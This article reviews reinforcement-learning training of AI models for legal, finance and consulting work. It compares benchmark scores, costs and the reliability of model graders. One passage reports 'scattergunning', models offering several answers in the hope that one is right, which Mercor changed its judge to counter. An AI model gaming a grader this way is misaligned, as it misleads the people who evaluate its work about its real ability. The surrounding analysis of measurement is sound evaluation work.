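The surrounding software also affects these scores. Before any training, Mercor fixed faults in the tools that gave the smaller model access to its files, including a slide tool that returned nothing even when it worked. Such fixes raised the model's average reward from 22.7 to 28.7 percent. In a trial run, the model also struggled to learn tasks graded by comparing files from before and after the work, until Mercor switched to a more accurate comparison tool.

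Scale AI's *Scaling enterprise agent performance with reinforcement learning via verifiable feedback loops* reports that open models trained on legal extraction and reasoning beat GPT-5 and two other leading models on accuracy and cost. A language model again supplied the reward for the legal work. For the project's other task, database queries, a program could run each query and compare the results.

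Paper Instruments trained Ultramarine 1 Flash from the open model GLM-5.3 Flash, using its model-written tasks and rubrics in finance, law, consulting and operations. Ultramarine scored an average of 4.1 points higher than the original model across six benchmarks. The largest gain, from 52.0 to 59.3, was on the company's internal test, and without that test the average gain is 3.4 points. Scores rose from 50.7 to 53.3 on FrontierFinance and from 52.8 to 57.0 on APEX-Agents.

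Some of the smaller gains could be noise. Mercor found that results on the 480 APEX-Agents tasks vary by 1 to 3 points between runs, and Ultramarine's smallest gain, on AutomationBench, was 1.4 points. Paper Instruments also took some of the original model's scores from public results, so not every comparison comes from running both models under the same conditions. The low cost is harder to dispute. On the internal test, Ultramarine cost $0.13 per task and scored higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which cost $8.19. Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher than both, at 65.5.

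The design of these benchmarks limits what the gains can show about judgement. According to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*, a language model grades answers on APEX-Agents using rubrics written by experts. Mercor (2026) says that every task in version 1.1, which Paper Instruments used, has one correct answer. The prompt doesn't settle every assumption, but the simulated company's emails and documents do, and the model being tested has to find the relevant ones. In the loan example, an old email might show that the company and its lenders had always treated factory closures as one-off costs. This removes the ambiguity in a realistic way and makes the answer much easier to check, but the model no longer has to choose between two defensible readings.

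Mercor changed the judge in version 1.1 to deal with "scattergunning", which apparently means offering several answers in the hope that one is right. A judge for the loan memo would need to distinguish scattergunning from a good memo, which reports both 4.2 and 3.82 and explains when each applies.

### How well do current models score?

Noeri's *A New Frontier of Self-Improving AIs* (November 2026) reports scores on two of the benchmarks in the next table, PRBench and Harvey LAB (a legal test from the company Harvey). Noeri sells specialised models and ran the tests itself. The other scores come from Paper Instruments.

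| Benchmark | Best general-purpose model in the comparison | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| PRBench, law and finance | Claude Opus 5.5, 55.4% | Noeri, 66.0% |
| Harvey LAB, law | Claude Opus 5.5, 18.5% | Noeri, 40.5% |
| FrontierFinance | GLM-5.3 Flash, 50.7 | Ultramarine, 53.3 |
| APEX-Agents 1.1 | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 64.3 | Ultramarine, 57.0 |

These comparisons leave out some of the strongest general models. On Paper Instruments' internal test, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both beat Claude Opus 5.5. Noeri's improvement can't be credited to training alone, because its method changes the data and the surrounding software as well as the model. Noeri's best PRBench score is 17 points higher than that of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the model it started from, but each task cost about seven times as much to run.

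The Harvey LAB scores are low partly because Noeri reports the share of tasks on which a model meets every criterion. If each task had 20 criteria and a model had an independent 92 percent chance of meeting each one, it would pass only 19 percent of tasks.

When Akyürek and colleagues introduced PRBench in November 2025, the best scores were 51 percent in finance and 50 percent in law. On the harder subsets they were 39 and 37 percent, with GPT-5 or GPT-5 Pro in the lead. Claude Opus 5.5's 55.4 percent would be a gain of about five points in a year if Noeri used the same tasks and grader. That is uncertain, because Noeri gives OpenAI's much newer GPT-6.2 Sol only 40.2 percent, about ten points below the best score of a year earlier. Either the tests differ or GPT-6.2 Sol's answers meet fewer criteria, perhaps because they are shorter.

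APEX-Agents scores are even harder to compare over time. In *APEX-Agents* (2026), the January paper that introduced the benchmark, the best model passed 24.0 percent of tasks in one attempt. The 64.3 in the table comes from a version with revised tasks and a different judge. It may also be a different kind of score, since Mercor's main score is now the average share of criteria met, which gives credit for partly finished work.

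### Are open-ended skills falling behind?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Bridgewater's experience supports their view. Newer frontier models were hardly better than older ones at sorting its documents, and GPT-5.4 cost 43 percent more than GPT-5.2 but was only marginally more accurate. The slow rise in PRBench scores, if real, also supports their view.

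Other results show steady progress on professional work. Akyürek and colleagues found that newer models consistently did better on PRBench. Paper Instruments' internal test gives all models the same tasks. On that test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.1 and GPT-6 Sol 61.4, while Claude Fable 5 scored 57.8 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.5. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* reports that the top score on the original APEX-Agents rose from 24 percent in January 2026 to 30 percent in February.

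These findings are compatible with a growing gap, because open-ended skills can improve steadily while checkable ones improve faster. Percentages from different tests do not show which skill is improving faster, since five points on PRBench and five points on a mathematics test are not the same amount of progress.

Even within PRBench, models don't always find checkable criteria easier than open-ended ones. Akyürek and colleagues report that models did better on following instructions and practical usefulness than on correctness and showing how they reached their conclusions, even though one would expect correctness to be easier to train. These scores are weak evidence about the models' relative abilities, however, because they depend on how demanding the experts made each type of criterion.

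Open-ended tasks can also be difficult in two different ways. Much of what makes a good legal memo is in textbooks and court decisions, so a generally more capable model should write a better one. Whether Bridgewater's investors would find an article interesting depends on preferences that are mostly unwritten. A more capable model can't deduce them, but a model trained on the investors' labels gained 40 points. Slow progress on Bridgewater's tasks may therefore be due more to missing information than to a limit on how well models can be trained to use judgement.

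### How much of the gain depends on model graders?

| Study | Source of the reward | Judge of the result | Before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | Labels from vendors and investors | Investors' labels on new documents | 44.8% to 84.7% |
| Sun and colleagues | Market return, adjusted by a model | The market | 32.6% to 37.8% in China, 16.9% to 15.3% in the US |
| Bansal and colleagues | A program, plus a model with experts' rubric | A program, plus two outside models | 71.9% to 74.0% |
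| Mercor | A model | A model with experts' rubrics | 16.1% to 27.3% |
| Paper Instruments | Model-written rubrics | Six benchmarks, at least one graded by a model | 4.1 points higher on average |

The first three results would hold even if model graders were unreliable, but their tasks are less like the loan memo: choosing a label or page, picking stocks and rewriting a search query. Mercor's gain comes from work much more like the memo, but it depends entirely on a model's grades. Ultramarine's gain on APEX-Agents also depends on a model's grades. Such grades need checking, because model and expert grades agreed only moderately on FrontierFinance.

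Model graders can judge the criteria correctly and still miss a decline in quality, as in the medical experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues. Mercor does not report any comparison without the rubric, or any blind comparison in which practising lawyers or bankers chose between work from before and after training. But it has released the trained models and the records of their test runs, so a law firm could have its own lawyers compare the two versions' work on the benchmark's 160 corporate law tasks without training a model itself.
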